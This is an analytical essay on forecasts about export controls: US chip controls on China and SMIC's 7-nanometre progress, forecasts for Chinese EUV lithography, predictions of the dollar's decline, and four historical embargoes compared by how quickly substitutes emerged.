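The October 2022 controls set the threshold for processors at 16 or 14 nanometres, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. SMIC had already made a more advanced chip. Columbia Threadneedle, an investment firm, notes that analysts had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine earlier that year. Markets were still surprised in 2023 when TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and found a 7-nanometre SMIC processor.

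American officials played down the discovery. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a House hearing that she had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale" (The Jakarta Post's *No evidence Huawei can make advanced smartphones in large volumes*, 2023). Her colleague Thea Kendler doubted the chip's yield and performance (Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*). Alan Estevez, who ran export controls, predicted that SMIC's older machines would "ossify over time" and that its process would get worse (AJOT's *SMIC 'Potentially' Broke Law If It Made Huawei Chip, US Says*).

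Raimondo may have been right about 2023, but by 2026 SMIC had a denser process and nearly full factories. Estevez's prediction has failed so far, though it hasn't had a fair test because China kept buying machines. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). The MATCH Act's ban on servicing would better test whether the machines ossify.

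Van Gerven argued in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale* that nobody should have been surprised that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips, since its DUV machines were good enough. Two chip analysts quoted by Defense One (2023) blamed weak controls, underestimated Chinese skill, and covert acquisition of technology.

Some observers then made the opposite mistake and overestimated China's progress. Sohail's *SMIC, Which Made The Kirin 9000S, Is Just Four Years Behind* relayed a claim that the controls were meant to keep China up to ten years behind and that the Kirin 9000S had cut the gap to four. But SMIC's best process in 2026 is still less dense than the one TSMC used for phone chips in 2020, so the gap has since grown to more than six years.

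### Dates for Chinese lithography machines

CCS Insight's *Chinese Chipmakers Look Inward for Equipment Suppliers* reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment showed a prototype immersion machine around 2020 and planned a production version for early 2022. China began producing immersion machines more than four years after that date (Li 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*), and a different company delivered them. Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that an earlier Chinese machine had also caused a stir, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

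None of the main forecasts for Chinese EUV machines has come due. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years". Reuters then revealed that China had a working prototype, which the government wanted to print working chips by 2028 (StratNews Global's *China's Manhattan Project Targets Semiconductors*). People close to the project thought 2030 more realistic, according to a copy of the report on SemiWiki. In October 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex promised to commercialise an EUV light source, one part of such a machine, within three to five years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 38 people answered a question from the pseudonymous DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023), in *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?*

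| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Prototype prints working chips | 2028 |
| People close to the project | The same | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Commercial light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Metaculus | A Chinese firm markets a machine | 80% chance before 2033 |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial use | Late 2030s |

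All of these could turn out to be right, because they describe different events that can be years apart. ASML took thirteen years to go from prototypes to mass production. The Chinese prototype shows that China got further by 2025 than many outsiders thought, but not that mass production will also come early.

### The dollar's predicted decline

Economists have been predicting the end of the dollar's dominance for half a century. In 1976 Charles Kindleberger wrote that the dollar was finished as international money. In 2005 Menzie Chinn and Jeffrey Frankel calculated that the euro might overtake the dollar as the main reserve currency by 2022, and in 2008 they moved the date up to 2015. In 2011 Arvind Subramanian thought the yuan could become the main reserve currency by about 2020 or soon after.

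Neither the euro nor the renminbi has come close to overtaking the dollar, and even the euro makes up only about 20% of the world's reserves. Some of the forecasts depended on conditions that were never met. Chinn and Frankel's earliest date required either that Britain join the euro or that the dollar keep losing value, and Subramanian's required that China open its financial system. But the forecasters were right about the direction. The dollar's share of reserves has fallen from about 71% in 1999 to 58%, or about half a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would fall below half in the early 2040s.

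People have also expected too much from financial sanctions. In April 2022, after the United States and its allies froze much of Russia's reserves, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by 1 to 2%. High oil prices explain part of the difference, but they wouldn't help China, which imports oil.

So supporters of American pressure have tended to underestimate how well the target would adapt, and its critics have tended to expect American advantages to disappear too soon. Each mistake suited the people who made it, since Kessler was defending controls that his department ran and Nvidia wanted permission to sell. Allowing for such mistakes needn't overturn the forecasts, though. If Epoch's estimate that Huawei will make 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 were too low by the same factor as Kessler's, the true figure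 would be 4%.

### Four earlier controls

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies withheld military and industrial technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which had 17 members by the end. Its export restrictions covered advanced computers and chipmaking machines. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, as Seymour Goodman described in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979). IBM had begun shipping the machines in 1965, and by the time Soviet copies went into production around 1972, it was selling the next generation.

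The Soviet Union made most of its own computers throughout, so its market shares would have suggested self-sufficiency even though its machines were years out of date. CoCom's controls were only partly responsible for this lag. Soviet planners gave factories little reason to improve their products, and the industry had few civilian customers to learn from. Companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied a Leningrad shipyard with milling equipment for quieter submarine propellers, and Western governments took years to find out.

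NATO's embargo on large steel pipe was much less successful. In 1962 NATO asked its members to stop selling the Soviet Union pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe, and West German firms had to abandon contracts for 163,000 tonnes. Britain refused to take part. Soviet mills learned to make the pipe themselves, and the pipeline opened in 1964, about a year late. NATO dropped the embargo in 1966, and by 1970 West German firms were again selling Moscow large quantities of pipe.

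In 1999 the United States began treating commercial communications satellites as weapons for export purposes, after American companies had helped China investigate rocket failures. The change kept satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets. European manufacturers responded by designing satellites meant to contain no American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2005. Some of the parts later proved to be American, and their maker, Aeroflex, paid an $8 million penalty in 2013.

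The American aerospace industry often says that its share of the world satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. That comparison starts before the controls began in 1999 and spans the collapse of the telecoms boom. Customers also usually order only about twenty large satellites a year, so a few contracts can change market share substantially. In a Commerce Department survey, American companies attributed $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales between 2009 and 2012 to the controls, a smaller loss than the industry's figures suggest. Congress relaxed the controls in 2013 but kept the ban on exports to China. Brookings cites work by James Lewis of CSIS on other controls that weakened the technological lead they were meant to protect.

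In 2010, China reportedly restricted rare earth exports to Japan for about two months. Beijing denied it, and the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston found no clear sign of an embargo in Japanese import data. But China had also cut its worldwide export quotas by about 40% that year, and the price of dysprosium rose more than tenfold. Japan set aside about $1.2 billion for new supplies, recycling and substitutes. Its rare earth imports fell by about half in two years as manufacturers used less.

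| Control | Time to a substitute | Market before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom, computers | About 7 years for one generation, and never level | Soviet Union made most of its own throughout |
| NATO, steel pipe | About a year's delay | West German firms shut out, then back by 1970 |
| American satellites | 6 years | American share 73% in 1995, 25% in 2005 |
| Chinese rare earths | 2 to 3 years for the first large new supply | China's share of world mining 97% in 2010, 58% in 2020 |

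Japan's own dependence fell more slowly, because mining spread to other countries faster than refining did.

### What made substitution fast or slow

The pipe and satellite controls failed quickly because other countries could supply the same goods. Neither Britain nor Europe's satellite makers wanted to lose business for an American policy. CoCom lasted longer partly because it included nearly every country that made advanced computers. Today's chip controls are closer to CoCom in this respect, since few companies make EUV machines or high-bandwidth memory.

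How long a skill takes to learn matters as much. A steel mill can learn to roll wider pipe in a year, but ASML won its EUV monopoly only after a 30-year race, according to CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*.

EUV lithography grew out of work by universities, governments and companies in Japan, the United States and Europe, and each machine has more than 100,000 components. China has so far made more progress in the easier skills than in the harder ones. Chinese toolmakers have done well in etching and deposition, but in 2025 they supplied only about 12% of the country's inspection equipment and less than 5% of its lithography equipment, according to Yole Group.

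Spending can help China catch up sooner. CSET reports that the third phase of China's state chip fund is expected to invest over $47 billion, with lithography among its priorities. That is about forty times what Japan set aside in 2010. China also has a huge civilian chip industry for its toolmakers to learn from, which the Soviet Union lacked, so it should catch up faster than the Soviet Union did. However, Japan's spending improved its refining only slowly.

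### Why four cases are a weak guide

Of the four cases, only CoCom's controls on computers still kept the target well behind after ten years. That suggests a success rate of 25%, but with so few cases the 90% range runs from 8% to 66%, assuming every possible rate seemed equally likely beforehand. Even that range is too narrow, because people remember these cases for being dramatic and the goods have little in common.

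Low and colleagues face the same problem with lithography. They base their EUV forecast on ASML because no other company has brought an EUV machine to market. They could enlarge the sample by adding other complex technologies, but those would be less like EUV.

Minerals are an especially poor guide to chips. A kilogram of dysprosium does the same job in 2026 as it did in 2010, so a new refinery permanently replaces some of the Chinese supply. A factory that finally copies a chip, however, has caught up only with an old product. If computers double in power every two years, a country that stays seven years behind has machines about one-eleventh as powerful as the leader's (2^3.5 ≈ 11.3). Chris Miller's history of the industry, *Chip War* (2022), similarly argues that copying condemned the Soviet Union to stay behind.

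Under the present controls, China had a substitute for the chip named in the original rule within three years. In October 2022 the United States withheld chips as good as Nvidia's A100, which dated from 2020. By 2025 Huawei was selling the Ascend 910C, which is more than twice as fast as an A100 on paper, although it depended on foreign parts. But Nvidia's best chip was by then about five times as powerful as Huawei's. The advantage lasts only while Nvidia keeps improving its chips. If Nvidia's progress slowed, each chip that Huawei learned to make would stay useful for longer, and the history of minerals would become a better guide.
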